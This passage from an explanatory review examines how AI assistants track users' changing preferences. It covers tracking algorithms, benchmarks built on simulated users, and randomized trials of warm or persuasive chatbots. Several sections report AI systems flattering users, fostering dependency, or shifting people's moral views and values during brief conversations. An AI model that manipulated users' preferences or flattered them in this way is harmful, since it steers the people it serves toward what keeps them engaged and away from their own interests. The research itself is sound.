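2. It receives the user's rating and calculates the error, the absolute difference between the rating and the prediction.
3. It lowers its uncertainty about the features of that answer, as a standard method would.
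4. If the error is larger than the tracker, and the tracker is above 0.05, it adds uncertainty back for those same features. The amount is proportional to the square of the error, and the total can't exceed the starting level.
5. It updates the tracker.

After every 1,000 interactions, the system also retrains the network on up to 2,000 of the most recent ratings and rebuilds the matrix. The tracker follows the rule

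new tracker = 0.3 × old tracker + 0.7 × new error

Suppose the tracker for Petra is at 0.1 and she gives a short answer a rating 0.4 below the prediction. The new value is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31, so the bonus for trying uncertain answers roughly triples. The error also exceeds the tracker's old value, so the system restores some uncertainty. In a simplified version with 99 earlier ratings and one feature that always equals 1, this rating would cancel the confidence gained from about 14 of the earlier ones.

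The same thing would happen if Petra had pressed the wrong button. Only later ratings reveal whether her preferences changed. The tracker falls to 0.16 and then 0.12 if the next two errors return to 0.1, but rises to 0.37 and then 0.39 if they stay at 0.4. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe a detection delay of one interaction, but their proof shows only that the tracker reaches at least half the new level of error after one rating, not that the system can tell a change in preference from a mistaken rating. The rule for restoring uncertainty applied in about 40% of interactions, so it isn't reserved for rare events.

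The main test used PRISM, the 2023 ratings that Kirk and colleagues later followed up. After training on half of each user's data, the researchers reversed all the ratings of some users, so that those users' favourite answers became their least liked. With ratings reversed for half the users, PEARL's average reward was 0.641. A greedy system, which keeps learning but always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating, scored 0.601. PEARL's gain was therefore 4.0 points on a 100-point scale, of which 2.5 came from restoring uncertainty. Picking at random scored 0.542, and always picking the best answer would have scored 0.875.

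Methods that forget everything at the same rate did worse than PEARL. Keeping only a recent window of data scored 0.544 to 0.560, and discounting old evidence scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on the rate. Clearing the whole uncertainty matrix when errors rose scored 0.621. When no one's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy system 0.684, so watching for drift lowered the score only slightly.

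But the gain of 4.0 points appeared only after ten passes over the same conversations. On the first pass it was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. With a quarter of users reversed, the greedy system was 1.3 points ahead on the first pass, and with three-quarters reversed PEARL was 4.7 points ahead. The first pass is the more relevant result for a user like Petra, because a real user doesn't bring the same question back ten times and rate the same candidates identically each time.

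The experiment also didn't test the selective forgetting that motivated the method. Reversing all of a user's ratings turns someone who likes concise, accurate answers into someone who likes long, inaccurate ones. None of that person's old preferences remain valid, so PEARL could only preserve what it had learned about other users. Choosing when to forget also made little difference. A version that restored uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637, 0.4 points less than the version that did so only after surprising errors. When the reversal happened gradually over three passes, PEARL still beat the greedy system by 3.6 points at the end, but only 0.2 points of that lead came from restoring uncertainty.

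Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy didn't vary the amount of noise in the ratings. PRISM contains real people's careless ratings, but replaying one ten times makes it look like a firm opinion. The researchers also kept only conversations in which the four candidates' ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100, which removed many of the close comparisons where noise matters most. With a looser filter of 10 points, PEARL still led by 2.4 points.

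Their regret bound is too loose to be informative for an experiment of this size. Leaving out constants, they calculate a bound of about 215 for each user whose preferences shifted, over about 33 interactions. Each interaction can lose at most 1, so the regret couldn't exceed 33 anyway.

### Ignoring noise and ignoring change

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the noise in the user's choices. The method writes two answers to each request, one that follows the current estimate of the user's reward and one that also favours wording for which that estimate is uncertain. The user picks one, and the method refits the estimate to all the choices so far. GPT-4o played the user for 100 rounds, and the researchers reversed some of its choices. A separate program then scored how well the final answers matched the intended style.

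The score was 0.656 with no choices reversed, 0.649 with 30% reversed, 0.610 with 50% and 0.493 with 90%. An untrained reward model scored 0.451. When half the choices are reversed at random, they contain no information about the user's preference, and when 90% are reversed, most indicate the opposite of it. Some of the improvement over the untrained model must therefore have come from something other than learning the preference, which makes the small loss at 30% weaker evidence of robustness.

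Qu and colleagues also tested the timing of errors by reversing 60% of the choices within one third of the rounds. The score fell to 0.645 when this was the first third and to 0.643 when it was the middle third, but stayed at 0.656 when it was the last third. They interpret this as resilience once the program has learned a stable preference, but it could also prevent the program from tracking a change. If Petra's taste really changed in the last third, many of her choices would also contradict the earlier ones, and the program would probably ignore them as well. The method weights all 100 choices equally, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term shifts to future work.

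Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, tested a preference that moves. Their system summarizes product reviews for a shopper and keeps a set of weights, adding up to 1, for aspects such as packaging or fragrance. After the shopper rates a summary, the system multiplies each aspect's weight by

exp(learning rate × (rating − usual rating) × aspect's share of the summary)

and rescales the weights. Suppose a shopper's weights are 0.5 for packaging and 0.5 for fragrance, and she rates a summary entirely about fragrance 0.2 above her usual rating. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on fragrance rises to 0.55. Because the system subtracts her usual rating, it soon adjusts if she becomes more generous in general. But one irritable rating still counts against whatever the summary happened to emphasize.

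Roy and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with the total movement of the shopper's true weights. They note that the bound doesn't show how closely the estimates follow those weights, so they also simulated a user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. The estimates lagged behind the change. A version that chose review sentences partly at random recovered better than one that always chose the top-scoring sentences, because the second kept choosing sentences about the old aspect and learned little about the new one.

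### When the user is still finding out

These methods all treat a person's feedback as a possibly noisy report of what they currently like. But someone new to bookkeeping may not yet know which kind of explanation helps. Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan studied this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and learns from how well each one turns out. An assistant sees the choices but not the results, and can replace the person's choice with a different option.

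Suppose short answers satisfy Petra half the time and long ones 80% of the time, though she doesn't know this. She asks for the same style again after a good answer and switches after a bad one. On her own, she would in the long run get long answers about 71% of the time and be satisfied about 71% of the time. An assistant that knew her rule could treat each switch as a sign of a bad answer, work out that long answers satisfy her more often, and always provide them, which would satisfy her 80% of the time.

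If Petra instead tried each style a few times and settled on one, the assistant could learn nothing from her later choices about how the answers had turned out. Chan and colleagues prove that a person who does better than another when both act alone may do worse when both have the assistant's help. Performance with help depends partly on how well a person's choices communicate their experience.

The value of each style never changes in this example, but Petra moves from short answers towards long ones, and a tracking algorithm could record this as preference drift. Discounting her early choices would still be sensible, because she made them with less experience. But once she had that experience, it would be a mistake for the assistant to expect her to keep changing and go on discarding good evidence. The assistant could also settle on short answers after her first few requests, in which case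 she might never discover that long ones work better for her.

### Changes written by the experimenters

In the experiments on changing preferences, researchers chose when and how each preference changed. They replaced one scoring program with another, gave a simulated user a new persona, reversed recorded ratings or moved weights along a planned path. A complete reversal favours tracking methods because it produces large errors where the old model was most confident, which makes the change easy to detect, and because methods that fail to adapt then perform very poorly.

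Real changes are probably smaller and rarer. In Li and colleagues' repeated surveys, only 17.5% of planned events were followed by large moves in several preferences, even without correcting for noise. Under those conditions, the harm from false alarms could outweigh the benefit of faster adaptation, as suggested by PEARL's first-pass loss with a quarter of users reversed. A better test would use people whose preferences changed without an experimenter's intervention. For example, researchers could train on the PRISM ratings from 2023 and test which method adapts best to the ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected from some of the same people in 2025. They would also need repeated ratings within each year to measure the noise.

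The planned changes also don't depend on what the system does. Liang and colleagues' simulated users receive new personas no matter how well the assistant has served them, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy choose which users to reverse before the tracking begins. But real users may change because of the answers they receive. Dynamic regret doesn't measure this effect, because it compares each answer with the best one for the user's preferences at that moment. If an assistant's reassuring answers have made Petra need reassurance, and it now reassures her every time, it has no dynamic regret.

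## Tests of AI assistants on simulated users whose preferences change

In most of the tracking experiments, the algorithm received a rating or a correction after each answer. An assistant often gets neither, and may have to infer what a user now wants only from the news that she has become treasurer. Several groups published tests of this ability in 2026, using simulated users because records of real conversations don't show when or why a preference changed.

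### Six months of invented conversation

To build HorizonBench, Li and colleagues had three AI models each write six months of conversation for 120 invented users. A program stores each user's current preferences and links related ones, such as diet, choice of restaurant and evenings out. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the researchers' survey of real people. A change affects two to five linked preferences. The writing model generates the event and the new preferences together. A short conversation then mentions the event without stating what the user now prefers, though later conversations may show it. An average history has about 4,300 turns, roughly as much text as a 400-page book.

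The program can test a preference once 30 days have passed since the user last expressed it. It creates a point in a later conversation where the assistant's reply should depend on that preference, and a model writes five possible replies. One fits the user's current preference and the other four fit different ones. If the preference has changed, one of those four fits the old preference. The model being tested reads the whole history and picks a reply. A model that had missed the preference should pick the outdated reply about as often as the other wrong ones, so picking it unusually often suggests that the model found the old preference but failed to update it.

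One of the simulated users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a traditional Asian restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen rather than lecture. The assistant compares her heart to a temple mural that artisans are restoring with tiny strokes, and she asks it to keep that style. The program records that she prefers storytelling when she needs emotional support. Over more than 60 later conversations, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award. By the end of November, the program has changed this preference to step-by-step plans.

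On 4 December, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day on the rezoning of her block, so she asks for "a confidence jolt". The outdated reply has her imagine walking to City Hall at dawn. The correct reply gives her an opening line, an example to cite and a compromise to close with. The other replies offer questions to reflect on, quick tips and sympathy.

The answer key treats this as a lasting change. But a real Mei Ling might want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate, and might have wanted the same in September. In that case, her preferences would depend on context and wouldn't have drifted.

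### Scores below chance

The answers to multiple-choice questions about preferences are often easy to guess. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models scored far above chance on such questions but closer to chance when they judged one option at a time. The researchers suspect that models pick the option that looks different from the rest.

Li and colleagues therefore gave each of their 45,006 candidate questions to five models without the full history, and kept only the 4,245 (9.4%) that all five got wrong. If the models had guessed independently at random, all five would have missed about 33% of the questions, so the right reply must often have been guessable without the full history.

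Because of this filter, a model that guesses by picking the best-looking reply can score below chance. Suppose a model finds the relevant preference for 15% of the questions and picks the best-looking reply for the rest. The filter has removed most of the questions on which that reply is correct, so the model scores little more than 15%, while choosing at random would score 20%. Ten of the 25 models in the main test scored below 20%, including GPT-5 at 13.5%. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. These scores don't estimate how often an assistant would satisfy a real user. When the researchers required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by about 12 points.

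All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1% of questions answered correctly versus 27.9%). Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding a preference, changed or not, in a long history and matching it to a reply.

The models' mistakes give somewhat better evidence of a failure to update. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would fall on the outdated one. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%, 23 of them by more than chance would explain. However, the result depends heavily on which model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply's share of wrong answers was 38.2% in conversations written by OpenAI's o3, 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two models wrote the conversations for more than three-quarters of the questions,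 and on those questions wrong answers fell on the outdated reply about as often as an even spread would predict.

The 25% baseline also assumes that models would otherwise be equally likely to choose each wrong reply. A better baseline would be how often models choose the outdated reply without seeing the history.

The outdated reply made up a larger share of wrong answers, 47.7%, in a version with shorter histories, where users had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences also grew, to 5.7 points. The preference should have been easier to find in this version, so these results suggest a failure to update, though only 233 of its 1,778 questions involved a change.

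### Evidence that models find but don't use

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions about changed preferences. They first gave the models the full history, then only the conversations that showed the old preference, the life event and any later sign of the new preference. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change. In a fourth, each model read the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes, and answered from the notes.

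| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the typical history from 117,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5,300 didn't help, so length alone wasn't the obstacle. Stating the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had failed to infer the change from the event. The evidence for Argon is weaker than its 11-point gain suggests, because an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox, added as a control, also raised its score by 4.6 points. The same sentence barely changed Astra's score. Compared with that control, stating the change gained 21 points for Astra and less than 6 for Argon.

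Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had said what she wanted. The questions themselves may have caused some of the errors. Three people read the user's old preference and the life event for each of 60 questions, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of them. When Astra and Argon read single replies, each identified the preference the reply was meant to fit about 82% of the time. If these two problems are independent, the change can be inferred and the right reply recognized in about 71% of questions. Comparing the replies may help, so this isn't a strict ceiling, but Argon's 69% is close to it. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended preference, Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and Astra scored 33.3%. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain a good part of Argon's errors, but they explain few of Astra's.

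Retrieving only part of the history didn't help either. Li and colleagues tried the ten turns that best matched the question, by keywords or by meaning, and the ten most recent turns. Each method lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random found it for 22.1%. For example, a message about a restaurant fire has few words in common with a request for help with confidence before a debate.

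Ten of 4,300 turns is very little to keep, and a search designed to find life events might do better. The researchers also tried Mem0, a system that builds up memories as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with Mem0's memories and 19.3% with the full history, but it did poorly either way.

### Broken legs, frequent edits and repeated changes

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests changes in a user's circumstances, which can make an old preference irrelevant without changing it. For example, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. The researchers ask the assistant three questions about each of 400 such cases. In this case, they ask whether the user still cycles to work, request a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and ask for a commuting plan for the week.

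The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an acceptable answer 55.2% of the time. The researchers also built a prototype memory system, CUPMem, which checks each new piece of information against the stored entries it might invalidate and marks those entries as out of date.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | 80.5% | 90.0% |
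| Assumes the old fact is still true | 22.0% | 76.5% |
| Makes a request that depends on the new fact | 63.0% | 37.5% |

Gemini usually recognized that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it also usually accepted questions that assumed the fact was still true. The memory system CUPMem largely fixed this problem and raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it was much less successful on ordinary requests, which are probably the most common in practice. In another memory system, LightMem, the search found the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but even with that evidence available, 99% of the answers failed.

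Some of the expected answers are debatable. If a real user says she rides every day, that is the latest evidence, and her leg may have healed. In another case, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot. The model is expected to conclude that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could be on holiday.

In Memora, the benchmark that Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) present in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated users state their changes in conversation, but there are a great many of them. Over three months, each of ten users makes an average of 1,171 additions, updates and deletions to what the assistant should remember. The scoring rule penalizes outdated information:

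score = share of required items included − λ × share of outdated items used

Here λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of all items checked, and the score can't fall below zero. Suppose a good answer to Petra should use three current preferences and avoid one old one. If an answer uses all four preferences, its score is 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so the penalty is fairly mild.

On recommendations, the best memory system scored 68.9 out of 100 after one week of conversation but 45.6 after three months. GPT-5.2, which read as much of the conversation as fit in its context window, fell from 54.8 to 53.4. The memory systems wrote their answers with the weaker GPT-4o mini, so this comparison doesn't show that memory systems are worse, and the decline over time is more informative. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 faulty recommendations and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one case,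 the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) test models on preferences that change several times. In their PersonaMem-Evo benchmark, a user might enjoy strenuous hikes, avoid hiking after an injury, and then take up gentle trail walks. Eight models, all using the same memory system, each answered between 40.0% and 51.5% of 505 four-option questions correctly. The average rose from 47.3% to 49.0% with the addition of a log recording what had changed in memory and why.

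In a closer analysis, the memory contained all the evidence needed for 92.2% of the questions about a sequence of changes, but only 46.6% of the answers were right. Storing the evidence was also easier than using it in the other tests.

Xu and colleagues also report that models answered every question about an evolving preference correctly 40.0% of the time on average. The 505 questions form 313 groups, so at least 121 groups contain only one question, which limits how well this score measures whether a model can follow someone through a long series of changes.

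### What scripted changes can show

With simulated users, researchers know the correct answers and can vary one thing at a time. Li and colleagues could add a single sentence to a six-month history and measure its effect, which they couldn't have done with real people's records.

However, an AI model wrote the answer key. In HorizonBench, the program first selects which preferences will change, and the model then invents an event to explain all the changes. The survey of real people set how often preferences change and by how much, but not which preferences change after which event. Agreement among three annotators on the intended answer shows that the change is plausible, but not that people actually change this way. Petra might become treasurer and want the same answers as before. An assistant can therefore score well by sharing the writing model's assumptions about how people change.

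The mix of questions is also artificial, since 59% concern changed preferences. Training an assistant on this mix might make it predict change far too often.

These users also don't click carelessly or say things they don't mean. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) included such noise in its simulated conversations, alongside sudden, gradual, recurring and context-dependent changes in preference. A memory that favoured recent statements accepted 85.7% of real changes, but also 41.2% of sarcastic remarks, typos and other weak evidence. A fixed summary accepted less of the noise (25.4%) but also fewer of the real changes (62.8%). The paper's own system accepted 83.5% of real changes and 8.9% of the noise, after training on conversations from the same generator as the test.

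Even this system may accept too many wrong updates if real changes are rare. If a user makes ten misleading remarks for every real change, about half of the updates it accepts would be wrong, compared with about 83% for the memory that favours recent statements. Hossain and colleagues also had 40 people use an assistant for two to three weeks and label the preferences it extracted, which is a useful step towards testing with real changes.

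*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests assistants on preferences that can be established, uncertain or revised, and an assistant can fail by asking too many questions or too few. The simulated users in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) have context-dependent preferences and react to what the assistant does. Assistants that stored memory in files chose settings better than those that relied on retrieval, but they applied preferences in the wrong contexts.

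Uddin and colleagues argue that a system that fails in simulation is unlikely to succeed with real users, who are more ambiguous and contradict themselves. But real users can also help an assistant in ways that these tests often rule out. An assistant unsure about Mei Ling could ask whether she wanted a pep talk or a plan, but none of the five replies in HorizonBench includes that question. Success in simulation may not carry over to real users either. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, simulated users poorly matched the individual preferences of the people they imitated.

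Real users also adapt to the assistant they have. Hannah Li's *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two assistants that write emails. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but one succeeds with 70% of difficult requests and the other with 30%. The better assistant's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to send it harder requests. Over two rounds, it succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 87% for the worse one. Comparing raw success rates in live use would therefore favour the worse assistant, although a test with fixed requests would favour the better one.

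HorizonBench fixes both the requests and the whole six-month history, in which another model wrote the assistant's turns. As in the tracking experiments, the assistant under test cannot have caused any of the changes in preferences.

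## Randomized trials of exposure to AI systems

To find out whether an assistant changes what its users want, researchers have to give different people different assistants. Suppose Petra uses a warm, reassuring assistant for a month and ends up liking reassurance more. The assistant may have caused the change, but she has also done a month of bookkeeping and quarrelled with a neighbour. Now suppose a researcher recruits a thousand new treasurers and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether they get the warm assistant or a plain one. Both groups will do about as much bookkeeping, have about as many quarrels and answer questions about as carelessly. On average, these causes should change both groups' answers by the same amount, so subtraction removes them:

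effect of the warm assistant = average change with the warm assistant − average change with the plain one

If liking for reassurance rises by 6 points in the warm group and 4 points in the plain group, 2 points of the warm group's rise are due to the warm assistant. The other 4 come from something both groups shared, such as experience with accounts or with any assistant.

The result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the assistant changed Petra in particular. It is also misleading if people who dislike the warm assistant leave the trial, because those who remain will seem to have grown fond of it.

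### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomized trial with 2,028 UK adults. Participants talked to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" its replies were. The most relationship-seeking replies contained jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and growing self-disclosure, while the least were cold and formal.

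To control how relationship-seeking the model was, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's intermediate values as it generates text. They trained the vector on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector makes the model's replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers didn't use a prompt instruction, though it would have been simpler, because participants could have undone it by asking the model to change its style. In tests, such requests moved prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved a strongly steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

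The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions after a month without further conversations. People weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are weaker than comparisons within each study. About 91% of those who began the four weeks reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

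After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the two warmer, relationship-seeking settings 11 points more engaging than the two colder, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer models fell by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the colder models rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the colder models, as mere exposure would predict, and the rest from people tiring of the warmer ones. Data from users of the warmer models alone would have shown only a decline of about 3 points.

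People enjoyed the warm models more than the cold ones but rated them about equally helpful throughout the month (an average difference of 0.22 points).

People found the model most appealing at a warmth setting of 0.5 and liked it less at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median model from 2025 scored 0.28, fairly close to the most appealing setting.

Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. One possible reason is that the relationship-seeking models seemed more personal even without a memory. Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the model remembered them at 83.6 on a 0–100 scale with it and 33.0 without it. The memory summaries contained what participants had said about themselves, including their preferences, but nothing in the trial adjusted the model's warmth to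 their ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward learned from those ratings would have been useless.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in some addictions, for example, people pursue something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking through the ratings of engagingness and likeability. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed by asking people each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

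Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and the gap between the two kinds of model widened by almost a point a week. People's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with more relationship-seeking models.

At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking models also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely than the other group to seek AI companionship in future (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjustment for their answers at the start. Among people who had only a single session, the gap a month later was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Because the 5.8 points are a difference between groups, they could reflect a rise in the wish for companionship in one group or a fall in the other.

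The growth in separation distress is harder to interpret because most of it came in the final week, when the conversations ended for good rather than just until Monday. People may have been reacting to a sadder event rather than gradually becoming more attached. Random assignment does show that warmer models made the endings sadder.

The researchers also gave people the option to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time without extra pay, and 44% accepted. Acceptance was highest at moderate warmth, but the average difference between warm and cold models could be due to chance, partly because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye. Of those, 15.8% felt more negative about the model afterwards, so saying goodbye doesn't always indicate affection.

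Kirk and colleagues then classified participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. But that is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41% (0.68 × 0.41 ≈ 0.28). The 23.0% also includes people whose ratings hardly changed, because any rise or fall counted.

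The effect of random assignment is better evidence. The researchers estimate that one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. One additional person showed it for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm model, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

The stronger desire didn't seem to reflect better health. A month with relationship-seeking models changed people's emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations compared with relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their mood was slightly better right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

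### What a reward would learn from each

A reward trained on first-session ratings would overvalue warmth in later sessions. Suppose Petra's assistant must choose between a warm answer and a plain one, and the plain one is 6 points better for other reasons. If she is like the average participant, warmth is worth 11 points in the first session, so the warm answer wins. The value of warmth then falls by about 0.36 points per session and drops below 6 around the fifteenth. With a reward fixed after the first session, the assistant would keep choosing the warm answer, but with one that gave recent ratings more weight, it could switch to the plain answer.

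The early ratings gave the wrong size for the warm models' advantage, but those models were still ahead after four weeks. The early and later ratings would therefore have led to the same choice between answers that differed only in warmth.

A reward trained on wanting could move the other way. If the assistant learned from how often Petra came back, its estimate of the value of warmth might rise while her enjoyment fell. A better tracking algorithm would only follow the wrong measure more closely. However, the trial doesn't show that wanting leads people to return, because the researchers paid participants for their time.

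Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on ratings of single conversations helps explain why current models are so warm and flattering. This fits the PRISM-X finding that fine-tuning on people's feedback made models more sycophantic. The steering vector also increased sycophancy, raising the model's score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of strengths. Some of what the trial attributes to warmth may therefore be due to the model agreeing with users.

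Of these results, the stronger wish for AI companionship comes closest to an induced preference shift. The drop in engagingness may only be satiation with one style, and nobody tested whether the style regained its appeal after a break. People's beliefs about AI also changed, which could later affect what they want from it. Those who used relationship-seeking models rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious.

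### A shift that lasted minutes

One conversation can also change people's answers even when it isn't meant to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice on three dilemmas that people had posted online. In one, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner who liked where they lived. After writing each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled each of 19 briefly described people with different values.

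Before the second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the dilemma's considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main score was the importance people gave to personal values, such as success and freedom, minus the importance they gave to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Just after the conversation, the change in this score since the first questionnaire exceeded the control group's by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a six-point scale, or 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations. Most of the shift was towards success and status. After the third dilemma, the differences from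 the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

At the end, people who had talked to a model still expressed somewhat different values than in their own first answers. Their overall shift was a little over half as large as it had been just after the conversation. But the control group's score had also risen, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing between the groups. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that much of the models' influence had lasted.

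With 50 people per group, each of the final differences has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect. The shift may also have been tied to the second dilemma rather than fading with time, because the third questionnaire followed a different dilemma. A conversation about careers might make people think about success, for example, until a new topic replaces that thought. Rahman and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one the shift would be a momentary or context-dependent change rather than preference drift. Talking to a model also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may account for part of the shift.

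An assistant that asks for feedback at the end of every conversation would always be asking people in this temporary state. Petra's answers could be consistent across conversations and still differ from what she would say an hour later. To detect that, the developer would have to ask some of the questions at other times.

### A shift that lasted two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. Fifty-three people recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

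For four of the misdeeds, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four, it discussed a neutral subject, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the misdeed again right after each conversation, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

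| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as the neutral one, which suggests they hadn't noticed its purpose. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's opinions of the models didn't predict whose values shifted. Asking Petra whether her assistant has influenced her may therefore reveal little.

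But the direction of persuasion depended on the first rating, so noise could produce some of the same pattern. As in Chen and Risen's critique of the free-choice experiments, unusually high first ratings tend to fall the next time because of regression to the mean. If two ratings of the same misdeed have a correlation of 0.75, this effect alone should move an average of 7.5 a quarter of the way towards the overall average of about 5.5. The result would be 7.0, the same as the average just after the lenient conversations.

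Noise is a weaker explanation for the stricter judgments. It would produce a rise from 3.2 to 4.4 only if the correlation between first and second ratings were below 0.5, which seems low for ratings made a few minutes apart. The neutral conversations can't show whether noise caused the change, because their average combines high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise. Sorting the misdeeds in those conversations by the same rule would show how far ratings move without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

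They also emphasize that the effects grew over the two weeks, but the growth was too small to distinguish from chance. Noise in the ratings could also produce it, because people remember their first answer less well after two weeks than after five minutes. The correlation between first and later ratings should therefore fall, and the ratings should move further towards the average.

### Ratings that follow a displayed prediction

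Showing users a predicted rating can influence the feedback that a system learns from. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports an experiment in which people re-rated films. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction, but tended to shift toward a prediction set one point above or below their original rating.

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when people have only just formed an opinion. They showed 206 people an episode of a little-known sitcom and asked them to rate it from 1 to 5. Most participants saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Those who saw the high prediction before the episode gave it an average of 3.48, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

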